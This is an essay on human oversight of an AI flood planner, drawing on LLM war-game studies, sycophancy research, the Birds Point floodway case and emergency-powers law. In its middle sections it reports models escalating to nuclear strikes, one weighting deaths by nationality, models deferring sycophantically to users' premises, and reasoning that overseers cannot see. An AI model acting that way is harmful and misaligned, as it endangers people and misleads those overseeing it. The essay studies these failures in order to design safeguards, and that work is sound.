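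People can reasonably interpret evidence differently under threat, up to a point. An aircraft flying towards a ship is more likely to be hostile during a battle than in peacetime. Suppose the crew initially puts the chance that the aircraft is an attacker at 20%. Suppose also that an attacker is eight times as likely as an airliner to be descending, and an airliner is eight times as likely as an attacker to be climbing. A report that the aircraft is descending should then raise the crew's estimate to 67%, while a report that it is climbing should lower it to 3%.

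The starting estimate of 20% already accounts for the battle, as it should. If fear of an attack also makes an operator read a climb as a descent, the crew counts the danger twice, and their estimate becomes 67% instead of 3%. A flood board member who dreads the river could misread a gauge in the same way. The dread is a fair reason to take a high reading seriously, but it isn't evidence that the river is rising, so someone who is not arguing for either plan should read the gauge aloud before the members discuss what it means.

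These cases became known because they ended in disaster or came close, while commands that follow good advice don't make the news, so the cases can't show how often people trust machines wrongly. The four also don't include anyone wrongly rejecting a machine's advice, though people sometimes die that way too. In July 2002, two aircraft were on a collision course over Überlingen in southern Germany. The automatic warning system told the crew of a Russian airliner to climb, but an air traffic controller who didn't know about that instruction told them to descend. The crew obeyed the controller. The crew of the other aircraft, a cargo jet, also descended, as their own warning system had told them to. The two aircraft collided, and all 71 people on board died.

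## What AI systems propose when survival is at stake

How far the flood board should rely on its planner depends partly on what AI systems tend to propose in an emergency. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which large language models, the AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, play leaders or advisers in imaginary crises. These experiments are relevant to the planner if a language model picks the responses to simulate or writes the recommendation. Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran the best-known of these experiments. He says in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) that such models already advise human strategists, though nobody is giving a chatbot control of nuclear missiles.

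### Twenty-one nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played each other six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The seven scenarios ranged from a test of an alliance to a fight for a regime's survival. Every turn, each side predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

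No model ever chose accommodation or withdrawal. The models used none of the eight actions that yielded anything, not even the mildest, a symbolic concession. The most conciliatory action they chose was returning all forces to their starting positions, which they did 45 times, or in about 7% of choices.

However, the models had little reason to concede under the game's rules. The side that chose the more aggressive action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Civilian deaths did not affect the result. The models' refusal to give ground is therefore weak evidence that they would fail to consider conceding when advising a real government.

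Deadlines changed who won. Leaving out the games in which a model played itself, the results were:

| Model | Games won without a deadline | Games won with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 (100%) | 2 of 6 (33%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 (0%) | 6 of 8 (75%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 (25%) | 3 of 8 (38%) |

GPT-5.2 started winning because it became more aggressive. Payne gave each action a score that the models could not see: 175 for moving nuclear weapons forward, 450 for a limited nuclear strike, 850 for threatening major cities and 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. The median score of GPT-5.2's highest-scoring action in a game was 175 without a deadline and 900 with one. Claude's median was about 850 in both cases.

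Payne reports that at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of games. That figure may be too high, because he counts every action that scores 450 or more, and the actions at 850 and 950 are threats.

GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn of a contest over mineral deposits. It reasoned that there was "no future turn to recover" and that the alternative to a nuclear strike was "certain strategic defeat", then ordered a limited strike and won. Its claim was nearly true, because the side holding more territory at the deadline would get everything. People also take bigger risks when they expect to fall short of a threshold, so the model's behaviour under a deadline need not be a malfunction. But a nuclear strike was out of proportion to the mining concession at stake.

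The regime-survival scenario is closer to the flood case. Its briefing warned that defeat would mean prison or execution for the leaders and the end of the nation's independence, and that "all options must be considered". GPT-5.2 won one of its two games in this scenario and lost the other. In one game, it held back for 18 turns, then chose several tactical nuclear strikes, which it called "strictly limited to military targets". An accident rule in the simulation escalated these strikes into all-out nuclear war.

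That rule also caused GPT-5.2's only other all-out attack. The third all-out attack in the tournament, by Gemini, was the only one a model chose. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique of the experiment, counts 46 accidents in the 21 games and objects that the accidents could only make an action more aggressive.

Models sometimes noticed that they might be misjudging the danger. In one game, Claude wrote that it might be "under-weighing the risks of continued escalation" but threatened the other side's cities in the same turn. Likewise, a caveat in the planner's report would not show that the planner had allowed for the problem. Claude did better in a scenario where it was told that the enemy was about to launch and that hesitation meant annihilation. It pointed out significant gaps in the intelligence, held back at first, and eventually won.

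Twenty-one games are too few to give reliable percentages, and developers have since replaced these models. The deadline games also had different stories from the open-ended ones, and several of those stories stressed annihilation or total loss, so the deadline may not explain the whole change. However, Payne mentions that in early rounds without an enforced deadline, GPT-5.2 tended to de-escalate even when told that survival required striking first. This suggests the deadline affected its choices more than the threat to survival did.

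### Why the models escalated

Panda and Reddie (2026) suggest in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that the models learned to escalate from their training texts. Published work on nuclear strategy covers threats and resolve at length but includes little on how to end a war or tolerate defeat. An AI flood planner trained on accounts of heroic rescues might have a similar gap. Nobody has shown, however, that training texts caused Payne's results.

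League and Dawson (2026) instead suspect, in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, that AI players escalate because of the objective they are given. Their players avoided war in a border crisis, and did so again after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. The players used nuclear weapons only when League and Dawson gave that side the explicit objective of settling the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. Their players could also invent their own moves, whereas Payne's chose from a list, and League and Dawson don't know which difference between the studies mattered.

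If the objective given to an AI system affects what it proposes, overseers can pass on their own commitment to the mission through that objective. For example, if a board tells its AI planner to save the town and doesn't mention the valley, the planner may propose plans that ignore effects on the valley.

### Newer tests

A useful planner would propose drastic action more often when it is necessary than when it is needless. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, tested something similar by asking nine models to advise a country competing for a resource with a rival that could not retaliate. The country was losing, level or already certain to win, so that a nuclear launch was respectively the only way to win, a way to make sure of winning, or pointless. Each model answered 30 times in each situation. These are some of the launch rates with English prompts:

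| Model | Losing | Level | Certain to win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 93% | 40% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 33% | 7% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100% | 100% | 53% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

When its side was losing, Opus wrote that the nuclear option was "The ONLY path to victory", and under the rules it was right. An overseer could infer from Opus's advice to launch that the country was losing, but could infer nothing from the same advice by GPT-5.2, which gave it every time. Haiku had the opposite fault, since it seldom proposed a launch even when nothing else would win. (Winning a resource would not justify destroying a country, so the test measures whether advice follows necessity, and not whether the advice is right.)

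The prompt presented the task as a game, said that the leadership expected to win and never mentioned civilians, all of which probably encouraged launches. The wording of the instructions also had a large effect. Sonnet's rate of pointless launches rose from 40% to 93% when Touchent told it to write out all its analysis in English, but was 37% when he told it to reason in Japanese. Asking a planner to explain its reasoning may therefore change its proposal, possibly for the worse.

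A much larger test found a smaller effect of survival pressure. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) collected about 380,000 answers from eight models for *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. They added two sentences to some crisis prompts, one saying that the state's survival was in danger and the other raising a nuclear strike as a possible response. When the second sentence raised a strategic nuclear strike, three models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons more often, by 4.1 to 8.3 percentage points. The other five showed no significant change. Every model chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2% of its crisis answers.

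The two sentences appeared together, so the test can't show the effect of the threat to survival alone. The advice was also unstable. Each model answered every prompt five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of the crisis prompts. A flood board that asks once may therefore act on a proposal that the planner wouldn't give if asked again.

*I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (Fitoussi, 2026), an informal test on a personal blog, looked at whose deaths models accept. In the scenario, an enemy was about to kill 1,000 civilians, and the only way to stop it was a strike that would kill 1,000 civilians on the other side. Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose to strike in 27 of 32 trials when the strike would kill Iranians, 21 when it would kill people from a fictional country and none when it would kill Americans. Claude Opus 5.5 did not show this pattern. A planner with a similar preference would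 in effect decide for itself how much deaths in the valley count, and the board might never notice.

Fitoussi wrote the only-way claim into his prompt, and other researchers have done much the same. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) gives models two options and an urgent message from a commander that any delay will mean total failure. Such tests can show what models do if they believe the claim, but not how often a model would make it falsely. The flood board needs that figure to judge how far to trust the planner when it makes the claim.

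### Whether AI advisers escalate commitment

The planner has past decisions too, since it recommended raising the levee and postponing the evacuation. Barkett and colleagues tested whether such a history affects a language model by adapting Staw's investment experiment for OpenAI's o4-mini in 6,500 trials. When the first investment choice failed, the model gave the failing division $4.65 million of the $20 million if it had made that choice itself, and $5.18 million if it had inherited it. Staw's students, by contrast, gave more when they had made the first choice themselves.

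In another 2,000 trials, the model advised an executive who had made the first investment alone. In the 500 trials where the executive proposed reinvesting after a failure, the model never backed it. The paper also reports that after a success, the model backed moving the money to the other, weaker division in 85.8% of trials. This advice is so strange, and so unlike the model's own choices, that the researchers may have miscoded some answers, which makes the reassuring result after failures less certain.

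The model seemed to do worse when two copies decided together. When they discussed a failing investment as equals, they escalated in 99.2% of trials, compared with 46.2% when one copy decided and the other only advised. However, the paper's figures for this experiment conflict. One division received an average of 46% of the money in one group and 99% in the other. The groups were almost the same size, yet the paper reports an overall average of 49%. If the result is real, a second copy of the planner could strengthen a mistake instead of catching it.

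In the last experiment, the model played an executive who had championed a failing division for over 20 years, owned stock options tied to it, and faced a divorce and a child's college fees. It gave that division an average of 68.95% of a $50 million budget. Barkett and colleagues compared this with an even split, but they had no comparison group to show that the model would split the money evenly without the personal stake. In the first experiment, the model gave a failing division 23%, which suggests that the stake mattered, though the two tasks differed in other ways. The planner has no such personal stake, but an operator could give it a similar one by telling it that its reputation depends on the levee.

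### How a false only-way claim can arise without deceit

An AI planner can falsely claim that only its plan will work, without trying to deceive the board. This can happen when its search is too narrow and misses another response that would have worked. The planner might stop at the first plan that succeeds in its simulation, or underrate an evacuation route that a board member suggested. *Position* (Matlin, 2026) lists a "failure of strategic imagination" among the dangers of using language models in war games.

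The people who set the task can also narrow the search. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of their crisis questions, models chose it in 12 of 64 answers. Across all the topics, models that chose it mostly combined listed options or attached conditions to them. In the flood case, a model might propose starting the evacuation and opening the floodgate only if the buses stall. A planner can't propose this if its software accepts just one option.

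Another cause is sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Developers train models partly on people's ratings, and people often rate agreement highly. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did. In their experiments, participants who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and trusted that model more.

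Models also give way when a user objects. In *SycEval*, Fanous and colleagues (2025) challenged three older models' answers to mathematical and medical questions. The models changed a wrong answer to a right one in about 44% of cases and a right answer to a wrong one in about 15%. Giving way therefore often improved the answer, as it would if a board member corrected the planner's map. But if the chair writes that an evacuation is out of the question and asks what else could save the town, the planner may accept the premise and present it to the board as its own finding. Likewise, if the board hates the idea of flooding the valley, the planner may agree that the valley should not be flooded, and the board could wrongly reject the option.

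Persuasive wording can turn a sound but uncertain finding into a false claim. For example, "Of the five responses simulated, only flooding worked" can become "Only flooding can save the town", which is shorter and more convincing. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports on nearly 77,000 people who discussed political issues with language models. The models were most persuasive when they packed their messages with facts and evidence, but the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. The participants were not in danger and had no decision to make, so the size of the effect may differ in a flood.

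Wording affects models as well as people. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) reports that models' advice depends on whether a prompt describes the same odds as a 60% chance of success or a 40% chance of no success. *Framing Matters* (2026) uses moral dilemmas that vary the language but keep the facts the same. In one version, the narrator calls an existential threat "undeniable" and sacrificing a child "the one action that will prevent it".

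Urgent language alone can change how models behave. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026), models negotiated under a time limit. They reached the most deals when each turn began with a reminder of urgency without the time remaining, fewer when each turn showed the seconds left, and the fewest when they learned the limit only at the start. An official who marks every message to the planner as urgent might similarly make it settle on a plan sooner, even with hours to spare.

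The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, so overseers cannot rely on reading a model's reasoning to learn how it arrived at a proposal.

### What developers' rules require

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish rules for how their models should behave. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, sets a few absolute limits, such as never helping to create weapons capable of mass casualties. Anthropic wants Claude to keep to these limits even when an argument for crossing them seems compelling, including an argument Claude came up with itself. The limits probably don't cover flooding a valley on a public body's orders, so Claude would have to weigh the harm against the benefit. Anthropic also wants Claude to be especially cautious before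 destructive actions, because that is when pausing for human confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay.

Anthropic forbids Claude to manipulate people with techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses, and allows appeals to emotion only when they are accurate and relevant. A planner following this rule could tell the board that 2,000 people may drown, if its forecast supports that, but could not use the board's fear to rush its decision. Anthropic also asks Claude to be sceptical of appeals to urgency. In its Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models not to manipulate or flatter users, to express uncertainty where appropriate, and to limit the side effects of their actions and inform people about them.

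The rules against manipulation would not stop a planner that has searched too narrowly and believes its own claim. The requirement to express uncertainty is more useful, because the planner can meet it by stating which responses it simulated and which it did not. A model can also be too cautious. Anthropic warns that an unhelpful answer is never automatically safe, and a planner that left out the floodgate option because it was shocking could lead the board to unknowingly pass up the only action that would save the town.

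These documents describe what the companies want, and training only partly achieves it. The war games are a poor test of whether models comply with the documents, because the models were playing leaders or advisers in imaginary conflicts, and in Touchent's game they served a leadership that expected to win. Anthropic notes that its constitution covers its general-access models and that some specialised models don't fully fit it. A town that buys an AI flood planner should therefore ask which rules apply to its model.

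## Rules fixed before the emergency

A flood board can write rules for itself while the river is low. Philosophers and economists call this precommitment, which means restricting one's future options because one expects to choose badly later. In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses has his sailors tie him to the mast before they pass the Sirens, whose song would otherwise lure him to his death.

A board that writes its rules in a dry summer is under no survival pressure and has no postponed evacuation to defend. It can spend weeks looking for routes like the farm track, and it can ask the valley's residents what warning and compensation they would want. Jon Elster, the philosopher who developed the theory, later pointed out that people who write constitutions often mean to bind others rather than themselves. A town's rule about flooding its neighbours also binds others, which is a reason to give the valley's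 residents a vote on it.

The drawback of precommitment is that the rule may fit the real emergency badly. Suppose flooding the valley has an 80% chance of saving the town, evacuation has a 50% chance, and flooding would kill 60 people. The board calculates that flooding is worthwhile if the threat has more than a 10% chance of being real, and makes that threshold a rule. When the emergency comes, many of the valley's residents have already left and flooding would kill only 30, so the threshold should now be 5%. If the threat has a 7% chance of being real, the rule forbids flooding the valley, even though doing so would save an expected 42 lives in the town and kill 30 people. The rule is still worth having if its mistakes do less harm than those a frightened board would make.

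### Trigger levels

A trigger level is a reading that the board must see before it may act, such as 20 feet on the town's river gauge. The planner can't change the reading by writing a persuasive report. But an evacuation might still work when the river is that high, so the board also has to check the alternatives.

A trigger can also require action. A rule against flooding the valley while the river is below 20 feet limits wrongful approvals. A second rule could limit wrongful refusals by requiring the board, when the river is above 22 feet, either to flood the valley or to record why it did not. Both levels have to allow time for preparation. If the river can rise two feet in a day and crews need a day to get ready, they have to start when the river is at least two feet below the level at which the gate must open.

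### The Birds Point–New Madrid floodway

Cairo, Illinois, is where the Ohio River joins the Mississippi. The Birds Point–New Madrid floodway, across the Mississippi in Missouri, is about 130,000 acres of farmland that the US Army Corps of Engineers can flood by blowing up a levee. Flooding it lowers the river and takes pressure off the other levees in the area.

The Corps' information paper *Birds Point-New Madrid Floodway* (2011) describes how long the preparation took. Congress authorised the floodway in 1928, and by 1942 the government had bought the right to flood 106,858 acres, at an average of $17 an acre. The Corps first used the floodway in 1937, when some residents armed themselves to stop it. Afterwards the Army's chief of engineers told Congress that he no longer thought any plan that meant deliberately flooding people's homes was satisfactory, even if the government had paid for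 the right to do so.

The Corps kept the floodway but made its use less likely, partly by raising the levees. In 1987 a House committee asked the Corps to look for alternatives. Engineers considered ideas including buying the land and letting the river overflow the levee unaided. They found that several would work but that the benefits would not justify the expense. When the 2011 flood came, the case against the alternatives therefore rested on years of study rather than a hurried search.

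The plan in force in 2011 dated from 1986 and tied each step to the river gauge at Cairo:

| Cairo gauge | Step |
|---|---|
| 56 feet | Send barges with the explosives and equipment |
| 59 feet | Start preparing the levee |
| 60 feet | Finish preparing |
| Before 61 feet, if forecasters expect a further rise | Blow up the levee on the order of the Mississippi River Commission's president |

The president could also give the order from 58 feet if the levees showed signs of severe stress.

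Camillo's *Divine Providence* (2012) gives the fullest account of what happened. He was the Commission's historian and attended the meetings, though he states in the preface that the conclusions are his and not the Corps'. Crews began loading the barges on 25 April, when the gauge read 54.5 feet. Major General John Peabody, who controlled reservoirs on the Ohio's tributaries, held back water, even behind dams that were under repair. Sheriffs ordered the floodway's 230 residents to leave. Missouri's governor opposed the opening but sent more than 700 members of the National Guard to help with the evacuation and protect the empty homes.

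Missouri also sued, arguing that the water would spread farm chemicals and fuel. A federal judge heard five hours of testimony and refused to stop the operation. An appeals court and the Supreme Court had also refused by the evening of 1 May. Preparations continued in the meantime, so the case did not delay the crews. Courts had also settled some of the legal questions long before the flood. A judge blocked an earlier version of the plan in 1983, and an appeals court reversed that ruling the next year.

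The decision belonged to the Commission's president, Major General Michael Walsh. Peabody advised him on 28 April to load the explosives as soon as possible. Colonel Vernie Reichling, who led the preparations, asked on 30 April to bring the barges to the levee, and the next morning he asked to start loading. Both times Walsh approved a smaller step. He agreed to loading that afternoon, with the gauge at about 59.9 feet, but lightning held up the work until 5 a.m. on 2 May. Three hours later, forecasters raised the expected crest to 63.5 feet.

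The river passed 61 feet that morning, while crews were still pumping explosives into pipes in the levee. They blew up the levee at 10:03 p.m., according to USGS's *New Madrid Floodway before and after breach*, and the river near Cairo fell almost half a foot in the first hour. On the morning of 5 May, the day the river was expected to crest, the gauge read 59.6 feet.

One estimate put the crop losses at $85 million and the wider economic loss at more than $156 million, excluding damage to buildings and roads. The foreword to Camillo's book records no deaths in the flood. The Southeast Missourian (2012) reported that the Corps maintains the opening prevented billions of dollars in damage. That estimate depends on how the levees would have held up at 63.5 feet, which nobody can know. But the water came within two feet of the top of the area's most important levee, and a break there would have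 flooded more than two million acres.

### What the Corps did well, and what it did late

Walsh had evidence for each part of the argument for flooding. The gauge and the leaking levees showed that the threat was real. Peabody was already using the main alternative, the reservoirs, and they were filling up. The Corps had used the floodway before, so the evidence of its effect did not come only from simulation. The residents had left, and the government had bought the right to flood most of the land.

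The timing is harder to defend. ProPublica's *How the Army Corps’ Hesitation Nearly Destroyed a City* concludes that delay and indecision led to millions of dollars in avoidable damage. Cairo was a poor, majority-black city of 2,800 people. Residents and the county engineer also blame the delay for flooding homes and farmland on the Illinois side. Camillo's book supports part of this criticism, showing that Walsh put off one step partly because it would alarm the public, the press and politicians. Loading late also left crews working in the rain on a levee the river had begun to overflow, and they ran short of explosives.

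Walsh had some reason to wait. The floodway had nearly been used in 1950, 1983 and 1997, but each time the river crested too low to require it. He could have loaded the explosives without committing to use them, but the engineer who knew the plan best warned him that removing them would take weeks or months and keep residents from going home. The Corps' information paper says only that crews could remove the explosives safely. A staged plan keeps a choice open only if its early stages are easy to reverse, and these were harder to reverse than they appeared.

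Walsh later told a U.S. Army Corps of Engineers newsletter that engineers had made these decisions more than 70 years earlier, when they designed the system. The engineers had decided much in advance, but Walsh still had to give the order. His staff could use the trigger to press him, and on 2 May Reichling reminded him that the river had already passed it.

The flood board would face a harder decision than Walsh did. His crews had days to empty the floodway, so the main harm was to property, while the board has three hours and expects 60 deaths.

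### When the forecast comes from an AI

At Birds Point, the trigger combined a gauge reading with a forecast of a further rise. The forecast came from the National Weather Service, which had no part in the decision to open the floodway. The flood board's planner both makes the forecast and has a part in the decision. This makes the gauge reading more important, because it is the part of the trigger that the planner doesn't supply. The rule should also prevent the planner from changing the trigger level or choosing which gauge counts.

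The board should also require a range of forecasts. On 23 April 2011, the Weather Service's models forecast levels at Cairo ranging from 51.3 to 62.3 feet. The lower figure would have required no action, and the higher one was above the trigger. A planner that showed only the highest figure would leave out most of what the board needed to know.

Ignoring the planner's forecast would also be a mistake. The river rose faster than forecasters expected on the night of 1 May, and an AI that predicted this could have given crews an extra day. Without a forecast, the board would have to start preparing at a lower river level, so it would more often prepare needlessly. The board can test a proposed trigger against records of past floods by counting how often the planner's forecast would have set it off and how often flooding the valley was necessary.

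### Actions that no emergency can authorise

A board can also list actions that it will never approve. The UN Convention against Torture, for example, accepts no exceptional circumstances, including war, as a justification for torture. Anthropic's absolute limits for Claude have a similar purpose. A ban saves time and spares the board a debate in which fear or a persuasive planner might lead it to approve the action.

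A ban does harm when the banned action turns out to be necessary. With a strong forecast and no alternative, flooding the valley saves an expected 1,380 lives, net of the deaths it causes. A ban on flooding would have to prevent 23 needless floods, each killing 60 people, to make up for one such case. The flood board should therefore probably not ban flooding altogether, but it could ban opening the gate before the valley's warning sirens have sounded. This would delay the flooding by a few minutes and might save many of the people there. Anyone can tell whether the sirens have sounded, whereas a ban on "endangering the valley" would require someone to decide how small a risk counts.

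The list will do little good if a frightened board can rewrite it. *Emergency Unamendability*, which discusses bans on amending a constitution during emergencies, notes that President George W. Bush's approval reached 90% after the attacks of 11 September 2001. An amendment limiting the legal protections of terrorism suspects might well have passed then. The town could bar changes to the list until the river has been below flood level for a month. That delay would also keep a badly written ban in force throughout the emergency, so the list should be short.

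### Separating the rescue from the approval

The board's duty to save the town can conflict with its duty to restrain the planner. The town could leave the rescue to the board and have a regional panel, with members from the valley, decide on drastic proposals. The panel would have no earlier decision to defend and would answer to people in both the town and the valley.

Neither Cairo nor Missouri made the decision at Birds Point, and different people managed the reservoirs, forecast the river, prepared the levee and gave the order. R.D. James, a Commission member who owned land in the floodway, took no part in the decision on loading. He still sat across the table from Walsh, and Camillo thinks his presence reminded Walsh of everyone who would lose property. A member who takes no part in a decision may still influence it by staying in the room.

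Splitting the work can also waste resources. Peabody complained that he had used up reservoir space to give Walsh time to load, while Walsh was holding the barges back. A separate panel for the flood board would need direct contact with the people running the rescue and information that doesn't come from the planner. The panel might also refuse too easily, because its members wouldn't have to face the town's families.

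### Emergency powers that expire

Some emergency decisions give officials continuing powers, such as the power to let the planner operate small sluices without asking. Officials may want to keep these powers after the danger passes. In the United States, a president can declare a national emergency and renew it each year without a vote in Congress. As Weitzman (2021) recounts, President Trump declared one in February 2019 over a "border security and humanitarian crisis". Congress voted to end it, but Trump vetoed the resolution.

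In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), Ackerman proposed making a state of emergency steadily harder to renew. The president could act alone only briefly, then a simple majority of the legislature could extend the emergency for about two months. Later two-month extensions would need 60%, then 70%, then 80%. A minority could therefore end an emergency that was no longer convincing. In his follow-up, *This Is Not a War* (2004), Ackerman returned to the danger he wanted to prevent, the permanent and widespread destruction of fundamental rights.

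Tribe and Gudridge (2004), in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, distrust talk of setting the Constitution aside in an emergency and would keep ordinary constitutional argument going throughout. They have a point, since a special regime can make extraordinary measures look normal. But Ackerman's proposal gives powers an end date, which ordinary law doesn't always do.

Requiring larger majorities for later renewals can also end a power that people still need. Suppose each of five board members independently has an 80% chance of supporting renewal. The power is renewed 94% of the time if renewal takes three votes, 74% if it takes four, and 33% if it takes all five. If all the members share the same fear, their votes aren't independent, and the rising threshold may not block any renewals. Expiry also can't undo an irreversible act, such as flooding a valley.

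### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 14 of the AI Act requires suppliers to build high-risk systems that people can oversee, but it doesn't set the level of danger at which overseers should approve a drastic action. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features, it requires at least two qualified people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers can exempt police, border and asylum work where they consider this disproportionate.

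Article 14 was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the law firm Cooley reports that an amending regulation postponing it came into force six days earlier. According to the trade association Leaseurope, it will now apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from December 2027 and to those built into products from August 2028. The flood planner may not count as high-risk in any case, because the Act's list covers systems used in supplying water and dispatching emergency services but doesn't plainly mention flood control. The Act also excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

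The Act allows some uses of AI to be approved after they begin. Police may use live facial recognition in public places only for a few purposes, and they normally need permission from a court or an independent authority first. In an urgent case they can start without it if they ask within 24 hours. If they are refused, they must stop at once and delete the results. When there is a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life, Article 46 similarly lets civil protection authorities use a high-risk system that hasn't passed the usual checks, provided they request permission during or soon after its use. If the regulator refuses, they must stop and discard the system's output.

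Article 46 could let a town use an unapproved flood planner in an emergency, which may be sensible if the alternative is having no forecast. But if approval is later refused, discarding the planner's output would not undo a flood in the valley. Approval after the fact suits reversible actions, so a town that uses an unchecked planner under this exception has more reason to insist on human approval before opening the gate.

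### Anthropic's fourteen-day wait

A fixed waiting period is a simple form of precommitment. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. The wait is meant to stop a new model from immediately speeding up the development of a more powerful one. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Amodei recommended waiting 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic may lengthen its wait.

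Staff can check whether a 14-day wait is over without having to agree on how dangerous the model is. The wait may still be too long for a harmless model or too short for a dangerous one. The rule is also voluntary. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, though, Amodei (2026) proposes legislation that would include speed limits, and hopes to formalise the company's own steps over time.

The town could impose a 14-day wait on each new version of the planner, though not on the decision to flood the valley, where a wait that long would be absurd. Engineers could use the time to test the new version on past floods before the board relies on it for drastic proposals.

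### What makes a rule hold

Leaders might break any rule when they think survival is at stake. Vermeule (2011) makes a version of this objection to Ackerman in *Self-Defeating Proposals*, arguing that the political forces that make limits on emergency powers necessary may also defeat them. A leader can also follow a rule's wording but stretch its meaning, for example by calling a distant danger imminent.

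A rule can fail, as the objection shows, but it can still help if breaking it is difficult or embarrassing. Breaking a rule is also sometimes right, because no rule fits every flood. A board could allow itself to depart from a trigger if it records a reason and a second body agrees. Further safeguards can make this exception harder to abuse.

**Outside enforcement.** Courts can stop officials who ignore a rule, but they may be reluctant to. In the 1984 Birds Point ruling, the appeals court called the decision to open the floodway "unreviewable". *The Pandemic Constitution* (Abiri and Guidi, 2021) describes both deference and resistance to emergency measures during the pandemic. Measurable triggers also make a judge's job easier, because a judge with only an hour can more easily decide whether the river had reached 61 feet than whether flooding was wise.

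An outside inspector needs access to the evidence and the freedom to report it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows that an inspector can have access without full freedom to report. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR had the right to disclose the removal, so readers at least know that evidence is missing.

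If the town publishes its trigger and shows the gauge online, residents can see when the board acts too early or too late. But publicity can make officials hesitate, as it did when Walsh worried about the reaction to moving the barges. Regular public drills might help by making people less likely to take the first preparations as a sign that the board has already decided.

**Physical limits** don't depend on anyone's willingness to obey. Parts of the Birds Point levee were low enough for the river to overflow them at 60.5 feet, and by the morning of 2 May it was doing so. In 1992 the Commission endorsed a plan to rely on natural overflow alone, which would have removed the need for an order. The plan required $140 million of other work, partly because models showed the river rising 3.7 feet higher at Cairo, and Congress never acted on it.

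The flood board could fit its gate with two locks that the planner can't operate, and give one key to an official in the valley. Neither the planner nor the board could then open the gate alone. But if the keyholder refused or the road to the gate flooded, the gate would stay shut even when the town needed it open. The town would have to agree in advance on who could replace the keyholder, and keep a spare key on the side of the river from which someone could reach the gate.

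## Reviewing the proposal when it arrives

The rules the flood board wrote in a dry summer limit when it may open the floodgate, but someone still has to judge the proposal when it arrives. The review below has six steps for the emergency and a seventh for the time between emergencies. The board gets the numbers for its decision rule by confirming the threat and working out alternatives. The other steps are meant to stop history, fear and deference from distorting those numbers.

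### 1. Confirm the threat from another source

To check the premise that the threat is real and fatal, the board asks people who don't use the planner's data to measure the danger. A worker can read the river gauge by eye, an engineer can walk the levee, and the national weather service can give its own forecast.

Suppose the board thinks there is a 50% chance that the threat is real. Suppose an outside check reports danger 90% of the time when the threat is real and 10% of the time when it isn't. A report of danger should then raise the board's estimate to 90%, and a report of safety should lower it to 10%. But if the outside forecaster relies on the same faulty rainfall data as the planner, the check might report danger 80% of the time when the threat isn't real. A report of danger would then raise the estimate only to 53%.

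The board could easily overlook this kind of overlap. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) warn in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that several organisations in infrastructure and public safety may buy the same AI system and so share its weaknesses. For example, the town upstream may be using the same AI planner.

People can also do a good check badly. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) analyses a person questioning a single model, and bases its guarantees on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person does the check incorrectly. If the worker at the gauge simply repeats the planner's warning one time in five, a confirmation from the better check raises the board's estimate to 77% instead of 90%.

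The evidence for this step comes mostly from real emergencies, such as the planned boarding of the Chinese ship, which officials called off after they looked at the underlying intelligence. Such cases show that a check can work, but not how often checks mislead. A stuck gauge could lead the board to dismiss a true warning, so someone should read a second gauge before the board relies on a single low reading.

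### 2. Bring in people with no part in the earlier decisions

In the newcomer test, board members imagine a judge who has no past decisions to defend. Here the board finds real outsiders, such as emergency managers from another county, and gives them the facts without mentioning last week's postponement.

Banks have tried something similar with loans. McNamara, Moon and Bromiley (2002) found in *Banking on commitment* that changing the decision-maker and monitoring decisions more closely both reduced escalation of commitment. But when the bank might intervene, some lenders resisted downgrading risky borrowers and escalated their commitment to them. If a bad rating triggers a review, a lender who doesn't want to be reviewed has a reason not to give that rating.

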